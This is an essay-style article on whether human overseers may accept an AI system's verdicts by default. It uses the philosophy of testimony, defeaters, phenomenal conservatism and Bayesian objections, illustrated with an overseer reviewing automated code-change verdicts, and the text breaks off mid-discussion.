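# Default trust in AI verdicts: when human overseers should accept a machine's judgement and what should make them stop

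## What accepting a machine's verdict by default means

Default trust is the policy of accepting an AI system's conclusions without first having evidence that the system is reliable, unless a reason not to accept them turns up. Overseers, the people responsible for accepting, rejecting or checking those conclusions, may find the policy tempting when conclusions arrive faster than anyone can check them. Philosophers have disagreed since David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century about the underlying question of whether a person may believe what a stranger says simply because the stranger has said it.

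An overseer at a software company might have to decide each day which of 1,000 proposed changes to the company's programs go live. An AI system examines each change and returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". At ten minutes a change, reading them all herself would take more than 160 hours, so she can check only a few dozen. She must decide on the rest using the verdicts and any other information that reaches her.

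*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has reached 25,000 reviewed changes a day. Meta built it after the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI coding agents, while the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

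### The two policies

For the verdicts she does not check, the overseer could follow either of these rules:

- *Accept unless there is a defeater.* She accepts a verdict as long as she has no information that removes or weakens her justification for accepting it. Philosophers call such information a defeater.
- *Accept only with positive evidence of reliability.* She accepts a verdict if she has evidence that the system is reliable on questions of this kind and, in addition, has no defeater.

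Both rules adapt principles about testimony, which in philosophy means anything one person tells another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls these principles "Presumptive Right" and "Positive Reasons". Positive Reasons also requires that the hearer's evidence of reliability not ultimately rest on testimony. Applied to machines, this condition would stop an overseer from counting a system's own statement of confidence as evidence that it is reliable.

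Much of the time, both rules lead to the same decision. If a year of spot checks has shown that the system is right about changes to button labels, the overseer accepts its next such verdict under either rule. The rules give different results when, for example, the system returns "safe" for a change to a component in a programming language that the company adopted last week. The tests pass, no colleague has objected, and the system has attached no warning, but nobody has yet checked any of its verdicts on that language. The change goes live under the first rule, while under the second it waits until someone reads it or gathers some evidence about how the system does on the new language.

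She might try to close the gap by citing the system's good overall record. Philosophers of testimony call this global reductionism, the view that a hearer needs evidence only that testimony in general is reliable. Elizabeth Fricker objects that testimony is too mixed a category, since friends are very reliable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. The objection is at least as strong against an AI system that has high accuracy in some domains and low accuracy in others, with no obvious boundary between them. A year of correct verdicts on button labels is weak evidence that the system's verdicts on a new language will be correct. So the second rule needs evidence about the kind of question at hand, and it leaves open how finely the overseer should divide questions into kinds.

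The first rule is also ambiguous. "No defeater" could mean only that the overseer does not have one. She could then satisfy the rule by not looking, since a verdict she never opens gives her no reasons for doubt. Some defenders of the presumptive right to believe testimony, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that the hearer must be on the lookout for defeaters and would notice one if it were there. With 1,000 verdicts a day, that is a substantial requirement, because the overseer, or some process she sets up, must look for defeaters even in the verdicts she ends up accepting.

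The usual complaints are that the first rule permits gullibility, since it would let a reader believe a random blogger they know nothing about, and that the second requires more checking than anyone has time to do. Companies mix the rules. At Meta, as Adams and colleagues describe, one AI tool makes changes from preset instructions, with each set covering one type of job, such as removing unused code. A set of instructions qualifies for release without human review only after 60 days with no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. This requires positive evidence, but about the source of the changes rather than the model that reviews them. Each change then goes through fixed filters, a risk score and a review by a language model. A single risk signal acts as a defeater and sends the change to a person. The reviewing model must also report a confidence of at least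 8 out of 10, but Positive Reasons would exclude such evidence unless someone had independently compared the scores with results.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A conclusion is defeasible if it is good enough to believe or act on now but further information could overturn it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the term to philosophy in 1948, and epistemologists later adopted it. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of a wall that looks grey. Someone who sees it can reasonably conclude that it is grey, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning that the light is dim, because a white wall could look grey in that light.

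Phenomenal conservatism offers one general argument for default trust. It holds that a seeming gives a person some justification for belief unless there is a defeater, such as evidence that the belief is false. A seeming is a mental state in which something appears to a person to be so before she makes any inference, as when a wall looks grey to her. An overseer who reads "safe" on her screen certainly has a seeming about the word, but it is less obvious that she has one about the code.

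Pollock distinguishes defeaters by what they count against. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false. Suppose the system returns "safe" for a change to the company's billing page, and a tester then shows that the new version lets customers open each other's invoices. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the source is unreliable in this case, whether or not the conclusion is true. Suppose instead that an engineer finds the system received only the first half of the billing file, because the file exceeded a length limit. The change may well be safe, but the system could have returned the same verdict whatever the second half contained.

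McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, gives Pollock's definition of an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt that the ground for a belief would be present only if the belief were true. The overseer can use this definition as a test. Her ground is the system's output, so she can ask whether the system would have returned "safe" only if the change were safe. The length limit gives her a reason to doubt that. McGrath adds that one piece of information can be a defeater of both sorts. The tester's demonstration would be an example if it also revealed that the system had examined last week's version of the file.

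The distinction affects what the overseer should do. After the tester's demonstration, she rejects the change. After the engineer discovers the length limit, she is roughly where she would be with no verdict, and she has to read the code or run the system again on the whole file. The demonstration counts against every argument that the billing change is safe, including a second AI system's agreement, but it may have no bearing on the other 999 verdicts. The length limit doesn't undermine the second system's agreement, but it removes the support for every verdict on a file above the limit, which could be a large part of the day's work.

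Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the engineer turns out to have looked at the log for the wrong day, the original verdict regains its support. When two equally trusted sources contradict each other and nothing else favours either one, Pollock advises withholding belief. For example, someone in a windowless room should withhold belief about whether it is raining if one reliable colleague reports rain and another reports none.

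### Three questions about one verdict

Deciding whether to trust a machine's verdict by default involves three questions. The first is whether an unsupported verdict of "safe" justifies the overseer in believing that the change is safe. The second is whether accepting such verdicts is a sensible policy for her, given the effort of checking and the harm from mistakes. The third is who has the burden of proof when somebody contests a verdict.

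A case modelled on the lottery paradox shows that whether to believe a verdict and whether to act on it are separate questions. Someone who holds a ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets has an excellent reason to think that any given ticket will lose, but if she concluded this about every ticket, she would contradict her knowledge that one will win. Pollock's solution is that she should conclude only that each ticket will very probably lose, not that it will. By the same reasoning, if an overseer learns that exactly one of the day's "safe" verdicts is wrong, but not which one, she should not believe outright that any particular change is safe. She still has to decide what to release, and that depends on how much damage one bad change could do and how quickly the company could reverse it.

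Many legal rules settle what to do without settling what to believe. In *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, Crummey (2025) describes legal presumptions as practical instructions for how a court should proceed until someone meets a particular burden of evidence. A judge can apply the presumption of innocence while suspecting that the defendant is guilty.

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) separates the requirement to have enough evidence for a view from the requirement to produce that evidence in an argument. Someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct needs to have evidence but does not normally have to argue for the claim, whereas someone who denies it does. In the software company, a rule might oblige any developer who contests an "unsafe" verdict to show that the change is harmless. Such a rule could save a great deal of time, but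 it would not justify believing an unsupported verdict.

Aijaz and colleagues go further, arguing that if the only aim is to find the truth, both sides of a question need the same amount of evidence. The amounts can differ when something else is at stake, such as an action that would be very risky if the proposition were false. If they are right, the overseer should want more support for "safe" than for "unsafe" on a change to the payment system, but perhaps not on a change to a button label. A defender of default trust can accept this and reply that the verdict is itself evidence, and is sufficient in ordinary cases. The disagreement is then about how much evidence a bare verdict provides.

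One answer to the question about belief is entitlement, a right to rely on a source without being able to give reasons for its reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares it with the right to vote, which citizens have whether or not they know it. Its defenders disagree about where it comes from. Fred Dretske grounds it in the fact that people cannot help forming certain beliefs, such as the belief that there is a bright screen in front of them. This gives little support to an overseer who can reject any verdict with a click. Tyler Burge includes the word of others among the things people may rely on, but requires that the route to belief is in fact reliable under normal circumstances. If Burge's account extends to AI systems at all, it is hard to apply when their reliability is uneven, because the overseer might have an entitlement for one programming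 language, lack it for another, and be unable to tell which is which.

Michael Williams argues against Dretske that someone whose belief is appropriately challenged must be able to defend it or lose the right to it. On that view, the questions about disputes and belief are connected, because a colleague's challenge can change what the overseer has the right to go on believing.

### What it means for a system to be opaque

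An AI system is opaque if the people who rely on it cannot follow or survey how it works. Philosophers first discussed opacity in relation to computer simulations. Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person who does not know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tightened this definition to focus on whether the steps can be surveyed, which amounts to saying that a process is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds both definitions too narrow and proposes that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits AI systems well, since a list of every multiplication inside a model would not explain why it passed the billing change.

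A system that is opaque in this sense may still answer a question that the overseer can inspect directly. The overseer can read the billing code and find the hole in it without knowing how the system missed it. Anyone with the time to look can therefore still find rebutting defeaters. Undercutting defeaters are harder to find because many of them depend on knowing how the system reached its answer. A cut-off input file is easy to detect because it leaves a trace outside the model.

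Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and they want auditors to test whether the people responsible for the work can explain it. This requirement is stricter than either of the two policies. A long, clean record could satisfy the demand for positive evidence even if the overseer understood nothing about the code she was releasing.

### Default trust and automation bias

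Default trust is a policy that people can have good reasons to adopt, whereas automation bias is an error they make in carrying out a policy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software for security flaws, uses the standard distinction from research on human operators between errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, describes the bias as a tendency to trust AI results without sufficient scrutiny and despite contradictions.

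The difference lies in the words "despite contradictions". Under default trust, an overseer stops accepting a verdict when something contradicts it. An overseer who has the tester's message about the invoices open, but still approves the billing change because the system returned "safe", is no longer following the policy. An overseer told to check everything can make the same mistake by clicking through the checks.

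A wrong outcome does not by itself show that the overseer made a mistake. If she accepts a false verdict when no defeater was present and a reasonable search would have found none, an experimenter may well score it as an error of commission. But she did what default trust requires, and any fault lies with the policy. High approval rates are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which Anthropic takes as a sign that manual review can become habitual. Anthropic also grants that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. An attentive reviewer would approve most of those too.

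People can also trust machines too little. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead operators to stop using an aid altogether, and some people show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's correct advice because it comes from a machine.

The evidence on default trust concerns belief, policy and disputes. Philosophical arguments are mostly about belief. The evidence on policy comes from calculations based on error rates and the effort of checking, laboratory experiments in which people receive right and wrong advice, and studies of professionals and of systems in everyday use. The evidence on disputes comes from cases in which courts presumed that machines were reliable unless the other party showed otherwise.

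## The case for and against taking things as they seem

People usually believe there is a table in front of them because they see one, without first checking that their eyes work. Phenomenal conservatism is the most general defence of this habit. The philosopher Michael Huemer named and defended it in his 2001 book *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*. Most of his critics accept that seeing a table can justify believing it is there. They deny that a seeming can justify a belief without other support, or that every kind of seeming can.

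### What the principle states

*Michael Huemer, Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, a set of critical notes on the book, quotes the 2001 version, which holds that if something seems true to a person, she thereby has "at least prima facie justification" for believing it. This justification can be defeated, but "thereby" means that she needs no separate reason to think her eyes or memory are reliable.

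Huemer revised the principle in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007) so that an undefeated seeming gives only "at least some degree of justification". He made the change because a weak and wavering appearance should not be enough for full justification. Suppose a woman glimpses a figure in fog who looks for a moment like her brother. If she has no defeater, the 2001 principle implies that she is justified in believing it is him, whereas the 2007 principle implies that she has some reason to believe it, which may not be enough. The 2007 version also covers justification in general, while the 2001 version covered only beliefs not inferred from other beliefs. In the survey chapter *Phenomenal Conservatism*, Moretti suggests that Huemer still accepts the stronger claim for clear and firm seemings, and that most of the dispute is about that claim.

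A seeming is different from a belief. A stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. A seeming also differs from an inclination to believe, since a person may be inclined to believe in heaven only because she wants it to exist. Most phenomenal conservatives think of seemings as experiences that present something as true, a quality they call forcefulness. Seeing a cat on a mat has this quality, but imagining the cat does not. Seemings need not involve the senses. For example, it seems true to most people who think about it that if a = b and b = c, then a = c.

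A closely related view is dogmatism, which *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (Pryor, 2000) defends for perception only. On this view, someone who has a visual experience of a hand has "immediate" justification for believing that there is a hand, meaning justification that does not rest on her justification for believing anything else. "Immediate" describes where the justification comes from, not how strong it is, and ordinary evidence can defeat such justification. If a ticker tape appeared at the bottom of her visual field with the message that she was a brain in a vat, she would have to deal with that evidence before trusting her eyes. A sceptic who merely points out that she *could* be a brain in a vat has given her no such evidence. Pryor also distinguishes being justified from being able to give a justification. A small child can justifiably believe that there is a dog in the room without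 being able to defend the belief in an argument.

### The regress of reasons and the range of ordinary beliefs

A detective believes that a suspect is guilty because the suspect's DNA was at the crime scene. She believes the DNA was there because investigators tested a hair, and they believed the hair was there because they saw it. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, an essay based on his side of a 2024 debate, Huemer uses this example to argue that chains of reasons end in seemings. Laurence BonJour replies that the investigators also need a reason to think that what they seem to see is likely to be true. Huemer answers that this reason would need another reason, and so on without end.

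The regress shows that the chain has to stop somewhere, but not that it stops at seemings. Some philosophers think it stops at acquaintance, a direct awareness of facts that, unlike a seeming, cannot be false. Reliabilists instead hold that a belief is justified if the method that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Huemer challenges the acquaintance view with the case of someone who has a perfectly realistic hallucination of a porcupine. She is not aware of any porcupine, since none is there, but she appears to have as good a reason for her belief as someone looking at a real one. He objects that reliabilism would make a brain in a vat, with experiences exactly like an ordinary person's, irrational all the time. Alvin Goldman, a reliabilist, accepts that the beliefs of someone deceived by a demon are unjustified in one strong sense, but says they are justified in a weaker one.

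A second argument is that the principle explains a great deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, an article by Huemer, applies it to perception, memory, mathematics, morality and knowledge of one's own mind, and uses it to explain how small children can have justified beliefs without ever having considered whether their senses are reliable.

Some defenders of the principle prefer Matthew McGrath's argument for it to Huemer's own. Suppose it seems to someone that the sun is rising, and she has no evidence that it isn't or that her eyes are misleading her. She could believe that it is rising, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. Disbelief would be unreasonable without contrary evidence, and McGrath thinks suspension would be too, which leaves belief. Chris Tucker objects that this may show only that the other attitudes would fit badly with the seeming. A person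 who believes for no reason that today is Tuesday is committed to believing that it is Tuesday or Wednesday, but this commitment doesn't justify her in believing it. Moretti replies that if the first person learned that there was a 50% chance that her seeming was inaccurate, belief would no longer be reasonable, even though the sun still seemed to be rising. A mere commitment to consistency would survive that news, just as the second person would stay committed to "Tuesday or Wednesday" for as long as she went on believing that it was Tuesday, whatever the evidence.

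The principle's wide range is also a reason to doubt it. The critical notes on Huemer's book point out that it seems to many people that there are electrons and that other people have minds. It seemed to the philosopher David Lewis that there are other possible worlds as concrete as this one. If the way things seem justifies belief, Lewis could have answered his critics by reporting how things seemed to him. The 2007 wording makes this easier to accept, since it would give Lewis only some justification, which his opponents' arguments might defeat.

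### The self-defeat argument

Huemer's most disputed argument is meant to show that nobody can justifiably reject phenomenal conservatism. In Moretti's reconstruction it runs roughly as follows:

1. People base all their beliefs on seemings, with exceptions such as self-deception and leaps of faith.
2. A belief is justified only if its basis is a source of justification for it.
3. So if seemings never justify, no belief is justified.
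4. If phenomenal conservatism is false, seemings never justify.
5. So if phenomenal conservatism is false, no belief is justified, including the belief that it is false.

Huemer supports premise 2 with the case of Henry, who knows several good arguments for the theory of evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept them. He later comes to believe the theory because his tarot reader tells him it is true. Henry had good reasons all along, but his belief is unjustified because he doesn't hold it for those reasons.

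Some critics of premise 1 say that people base at least some beliefs on facts they are directly acquainted with. Huemer answers that a person who has exactly the experience she would have if a cat were there will believe a cat is there, whether or not one is. Earl Conee objects that people accept some conclusions because they inferred them or were told them, even though the conclusions themselves do not seem true. Huemer can reply that such beliefs rest on premises that do seem true.

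Premise 4 is the weakest step. Phenomenal conservatism covers every seeming, so it is false if even one kind fails to justify belief. Someone who rejects it can still hold that many seemings justify belief. BonJour accepts intuition and introspection as sources of justification, but not sensory experience. He presumably bases his theory on intuitions, so he can reject Huemer's principle without undermining his own theory.

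Huemer anticipated this reply and set two conditions for it. First, the critic must draw a distinction that isn't arbitrary. Huemer illustrates this with an invented theory on which the only appearance that justifies anything is the appearance that the theory itself is true. The theory avoids self-defeat, but in an obviously worthless way. Second, the distinction must make a causal difference to what people believe. BonJour says that an intuition justifies a belief only if its content seems *necessarily* true. Yet people believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and would believe it even if they had no concept of necessity. Huemer argues that, on BonJour's theory, they therefore believe it for a reason that provides no justification.

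Peter Markie answers that a condition can enable a seeming to justify a belief without being part of the person's reason for holding it. A signature, for example, binds someone to a contract only if she is an adult, but the signature is still what binds her. If Markie is right, Huemer's causal condition is too strict, and the argument shows at most that some seemings must justify if anything does. That is a problem for someone who distrusts all seemings, but much less of one for someone who wants to exclude those with bad origins. Tucker and William Lycan, who both defend views like Huemer's, have distanced themselves from the argument, and Moretti considers it shaky.

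### Seemings that come from wishes or prejudice

Markie describes two prospectors looking at the same gold nugget. It looks like gold to one because she has learned to recognise gold by sight, and to the other, who has no such skill, because he badly wants it to be gold. Phenomenal conservatism appears to give them the same justification for believing that it is gold. Markie would count a seeming as justifying a belief only if it came from a certain kind of know-how, which the second prospector lacks.

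In an example from Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry. Her belief makes his face look angry to her, although it wouldn't look angry to anyone else. If she doesn't know about this influence and has no other defeater, the principle implies that her experience gives her some justification for the belief that produced it.

Huemer accepts this result. In *Evidence Is Seemings* he compares such cases to a false diary entry. A woman writes that she stroked a black cat today, because she irrationally believes that the dog beside her is a cat. Ten years later she has forgotten the incident and reads the entry. It is reasonable for her to believe it, and the entry's irrational origin makes no difference to what she should believe now. Matthew Skene suggests that critics are uncomfortable with the result because they judge Jill, who is irrational, and transfer that verdict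 to her belief. Tucker thinks that a person like Jill has justification but is blameworthy and lacks something else that knowledge requires.

The diary comparison is less persuasive for Jill than for the hopeful diarist. A reader of an old diary generally has independent reason to trust what her past self recorded, so a defender of background conditions can accept the diary case and still reject Jill's. Jill also holds her unjustified belief while she is looking at Jack, and could in principle ask why she holds it. But the two sides disagree only about people who don't know where their seemings come from. If Jill learned that her opinion of Jack was changing how his face looked to her, both sides would agree she had an undercutting defeater.

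### Absurd seemings

Other cases involve seemings with no intelligible source. Markie imagines a woman who looks at a walnut tree, and it seems to her that it was planted on April 24, 1914, though she has seen no sign and remembers nothing about the tree. Phenomenal conservatism gives this seeming the same standing as any other, so she has some justification for believing the date. In Michael Tooley's version, it seems to someone that a certain religion is true and that he should kill anyone who does not follow it.

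Huemer's main reply is that real people have defeaters for such beliefs. They know that nobody can tell when a tree was planted just by looking at it, and that people raised in different places hold incompatible religious convictions. A critic can stipulate that the person knows none of this, but Huemer doubts that anyone can vividly imagine a mind so unlike their own, or that intuitions about it carry much weight. He adds that acting on a belief with terrible consequences requires more justification than holding it, and the 2007 principle guarantees only some justification.

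The notes on Huemer's 2001 book challenge the reply about defeaters with the example of an invented god, Jod, who has never intervened on Earth but will reward those who die trying to kill unbelievers. Jod is defined so that no investigation could produce evidence against him before he acts. This rules out rebutting defeaters but not undercutting ones, since the believer can still learn that many people have had equally vivid experiences of gods who cannot all exist. Phenomenal conservatives must still accept that a believer who has never come across such evidence has some justification for a murderous belief. Huemer thinks this is tolerable, but his critics take it as a refutation.

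### White's Bayesian objection

White (2006) raises another objection in *Problems for Dogmatism*, arguing that even a normal appearance justifies a belief only if the person already has independent justification for rejecting the alternatives that would produce the same appearance. His argument uses Bayesian reasoning, which represents a person's confidence as probabilities and revises them by a rule when she gets new evidence.

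*A Puzzle for Dogmatism* (McBride, 2017) gives an example. A table is equally likely to be red or white. The light on it has a one-in-three chance of being red and is otherwise white, whatever the table's colour. A red table looks red in either light, while a white table looks red only in red light. Someone looks at the table, and it looks red.

| Possibility | Probability before looking | Probability after it looks red |
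|---|---|---|
| Red table, red light | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| Red table, white light | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| White table, red light | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| White table, white light | 0.333 | 0 |

The table looks red, which rules out a white table in white light. The probability of that case is shared among the other three in proportion to their starting values, so each grows by half. The probability that the table is red rises from 0.5 to 0.75, as one would expect. But the probability that it is *not* a white table in red light falls from 0.833 to 0.75, so the observer is now less confident that the light isn't misleading her.

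This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A white table in red light would be certain to look red, so looking red cannot be evidence against that possibility. In Jehle and Weatherson's general theorem, learning that something appears to be so never raises the probability that the appearance is not misleading. Since a red table is not a white table in red light, the observer can never be more confident that the table is red than that it isn't a white table in red light. Her final confidence that it is red therefore cannot be higher than her initial confidence that it wasn't a white table in red light. If the two colours are equally likely at the start, she can end up 95% confident that the table is red only if she initially gives red light a probability of about 5%. She would then already be about 97% confident that she wasn't facing a white table in red light. White concludes that the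 table's looking red doesn't by itself justify believing that it is red.

Some dogmatists respond by changing the rules of probability, but Nicholas Silins keeps the rules and questions White's conclusion. He accepts that the observer must have prior justification for ruling out the trick, but denies that her justification for believing that the table is red rests on that prior justification. Similarly, anyone justified in believing that there is a hand in front of her is also justified in believing that she exists, but her belief about the hand does not rest on her belief in her own existence. Moretti, in *The Bayesian Objection*, considers this a drawback, because Silins then has to explain how everyone comes to have justification against every possible trick.

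Moretti and Brian Miller instead question what the evidence is. In White's calculation the observer learns "the table looks red to me", a fact about her mind that is just as likely if the table is white and lit by red light as if it is red. Dogmatists say that her experience also supports "the table is red", a claim about the table itself that rules out a white table in red light. In *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, Miller therefore proposes that the experience should directly raise her confidence in that claim. He uses a rule from Richard Jeffrey that allows an experience to change a probability without making it 1.

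The proposal changes the result of the example. Suppose the observer becomes certain that the table looks red, and the experience also directly raises her confidence that it is red to 0.95. She can still rule out a white table in white light, so the remaining 0.05 goes to a white table in red light. Her confidence that there is no trick therefore rises from 0.833 to 0.95. These changes are consistent with the laws of probability, so White has not shown that dogmatism contradicts them.

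But the figure of 0.95 does not come from the laws of probability. If the observer knows that a third of the lamps in the building are red, then a quarter of the tables that look red to her will be white, and 0.75 is the right answer. A dogmatist can say that her knowledge of the lamps is a partial defeater. If she knows nothing about the lamps, White still requires her to have independent justification for denying that the light is red, and Pryor still says that she needs none. Wright, another critic, would say that she is entitled to assume, without evidence, that conditions are normal (*The Perils of Dogmatism*, 2007). Someone who accepts White's calculation can therefore still avoid scepticism, but she then gives up the claim that the look is enough by itself.

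### The problem of reflective awareness

Moretti's reply to White depends on the difference between a table looking red to someone and her believing that it looks red to her. Moretti agrees with White that someone who also has this belief should become less confident that there is no trick. This raises the question of what happens to the justification when a person notices how things look to her.

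McCain and Moretti, in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*, argue that an appearance loses its power to justify belief by itself once a person reflects on having it. Suppose a hiker sees a dog on the trail. While she attends only to the trail, she experiences the dog as present, and it would be odd for her not to believe in it. Then she reflects that she is having a visual experience of a dog, and understands that this is a representation, which can be wrong. According to McCain and Moretti, the image of the dog remains but loses its forcefulness, because she no longer experiences the dog as present. Since phenomenal conservatives say that appearances justify because of their forcefulness, the hiker now needs something more, such as evidence that she isn't hallucinating. An earlier version of the argument relied on the bootstrapping objection, which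 some phenomenal conservatives are prepared to resist, and the newer version is meant to work without it.

If they are right, the principle fails in the situation many philosophers wanted it for. A person who wonders whether her senses deceive her is thinking about how things appear to her, so she can't answer the sceptic by pointing to those appearances. Pryor, by contrast, thinks that awareness of one's experiences can provide an additional reason for belief, and that the immediate justification doesn't depend on this awareness. He doesn't suggest that noticing an experience weakens that justification.

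The argument depends on a claim about what happens in the hiker's mind, which McCain and Moretti support with examples, not experiments. A hiker who thinks "I am having a visual experience of a dog" will probably still step aside for it. Known illusions also make the claim harder to accept. Huemer's standard argument that seemings are not beliefs is that a stick in water still seems bent to someone who knows it is straight. If the seeming persists despite that knowledge, it is hard to see why merely noticing it would remove it. McCain and Moretti could say that only the image persists in both cases, but then it is less clear that the stick still *seems* bent in Huemer's sense.

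Their own theory, phenomenal explanationism, still holds that appearances can justify beliefs but explains why differently. An appearance justifies believing a claim when the claim's truth is a necessary part of the best explanation of the appearance, given everything else the person knows. A dog's presence is normally the best explanation of the hiker's experience, whether or not she has thought about it, and noticing the experience doesn't change that. The theory also gives critics another reason to reject premise 4 of the self-defeat argument, because it allows appearances to justify beliefs even if phenomenal conservatism is false.

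### How much a person's own seemings can justify

Phenomenal conservatives, Wright and explanationists can all agree that someone in an ordinary room may believe a table is red because it looks red, without first testing the lamps, and that she should stop relying on the look if she learns the light is red. They disagree about what justifies her belief. Huemer says it is the look alone, Wright says it is the look together with a warrant to assume normal conditions, and McCain and Moretti say it is that the table's being red best explains why it looks red. So there is a good case for trusting one's own clear seemings by default, but a weaker case for Huemer's claim that every seeming justifies belief without help from anything else.

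Even Pryor limits how far the default extends. A driver who sees her fuel gauge at "E" believes she is out of petrol as quickly as she forms any other perceptual belief, and without conscious inference. But Pryor says that her visual experience alone does not justify the belief, because she also relies on what she knows about cars and gauges.

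## Whether the default carries over to the output of an opaque machine

An AI verdict is more like Pryor's fuel gauge than like a red table, because an overseer who reads "safe" beside a change to the billing page hasn't seen the code. Even if she fully accepts phenomenal conservatism, she needs a further step to conclude from the verdict that the change is safe. The change might seem safe to her once she has read the verdict, she might accept the verdict as she would a colleague's word, or she might treat it as an instrument reading and rely on what she knows about the device.

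### When a verdict seems right

Many systems return an explanation with the verdict. Suppose the explanation for the billing change points to the line that checks a customer's identity before showing an invoice. If the overseer reads and understands that line, the change now seems safe to her, and a phenomenal conservative can say that this seeming justifies her belief. But the seeming is about code she has read. The system helped her find the line, and she could defend her belief without mentioning the system.

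She has time to do this for only a few dozen of the day's 1,000 changes. For the others, any impression that the change is safe comes from the wording of the explanation. The 2007 version of phenomenal conservatism still gives that impression some weight. Yet a well-written explanation may leave the same impression whether the verdict is true or false, and an overseer who has noticed this has an undercutting defeater. Often she will have no impression either way. She can accept a verdict about an encryption routine she doesn't understand without its content seeming true to her, as Conee says people do with much of what they hear. And if McCain and Moretti are right about reflective awareness, merely thinking of "safe" as the system's output would stop it from justifying belief by itself.

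### Accepting a verdict as testimony

A stranger says that she grew up in Spokane, and the person who asked her has no evidence for or against her honesty. Graham (2016) uses this example in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* to introduce the Acceptance Principle, which Tyler Burge defended in 1993. The principle, a version of Presumptive Right, holds that a person is entitled to accept what others present as true, provided she understands it, "unless there are stronger reasons not to". Reductionists reject it in favour of something like Positive Reasons. They would have the listener suspend belief until he has independent evidence that the stranger is sincere and competent, even if she really is from Spokane.

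Burge bases his argument for the principle on what an intelligible statement indicates about its source, not on how often people tell the truth. He holds that an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it, and that rational beings have mostly true beliefs because being rational involves having perception, memory and reasoning that work. An intelligible statement is therefore a defeasible sign of truth. This leaves a gap, because lying can be rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth, whatever the speaker's interests are. A liar uses reason against that function, and a listener may presume that this isn't happening unless she has special grounds to suspect it.

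Graham accepts the principle but doubts this argument for it, partly because a thing can have a function and still fail at it most of the time. A rabbit's alarm response has the function of detecting danger, and it does this well enough to keep rabbits alive even if most alarms are false. Similarly, reason could have the function of presenting truth even if most of what people say is not true. Much of what people tell each other also comes from perception, and by 2003 Burge no longer thought that perception had to be reliable, even in normal conditions. If the reliability of perception is an empirical matter, so is the reliability of what people report seeing.

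Graham remarks that the argument would apply equally to a Martian. Whether it applies to an AI system depends on whether the system's sentences are signs of a rational source, and Burge ties intelligible content to a source that has beliefs and intentions and interacts with the world. Someone who thinks that language models have no beliefs can say that the sentence "this change is safe" is still intelligible, but that intelligibility is no longer a sign of rationality now that machines can produce it without being rational. Someone who thinks that models do reason can keep the argument. A compromise would be to treat the people who wrote the training data as the rational source, though their rationality gives little support to a verdict about this billing change, which none of them ever considered.

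Burge's requirement of reliability in normal conditions creates a further difficulty. Normal conditions for an ability are roughly those in which people acquired it, and human beings acquired language, as a species and as children, among other human beings. The entitlement can outlast those conditions, so someone who has unknowingly moved to a town of habitual liars may go on believing what people say until she has a reason to think something is wrong. An overseer, however, knows that a machine produced the verdict. If that knowledge counts as a reason to think that conditions are abnormal, she loses the entitlement, while a reader who mistakes a model's message for a colleague's email keeps it. Burge could avoid this odd result by saying that a machine's involvement is not in itself a reason for doubt, but then he would need some other basis for thinking that understanding speech leads to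 true beliefs when the speaker is a machine.

Burge later gave up his claim that testimony can sometimes provide a priori justification, meaning justification that draws no support from sense experience. His example was a pupil who learns Pythagoras's theorem from a teacher without learning the proof. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, traces how Burge had abandoned the claim by 2011. People have to see or hear words to understand them, and Burge came to think that reliable seeing and hearing are part of what makes their understanding reliable. The justification is therefore empirical, though in his phrase "barely empirical". He kept the Acceptance Principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that he still regards a hearer's basic right to believe as an entitlement that she doesn't have to infer from anything else. This matters to an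 overseer deciding whether she needs evidence of reliability before she accepts a verdict, because Burge's answer for testimony in general did not change.

### Memory, the four-colour theorem and neural networks

Burge extended his view to computers in 1998, using the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that reduced the problem to 1,834 cases. A supercomputer took more than a month to work through them, and nobody has yet found a proof that people can check without a computer. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem only by experiment. He thought their argument needed the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which nobody can establish by pure reasoning.

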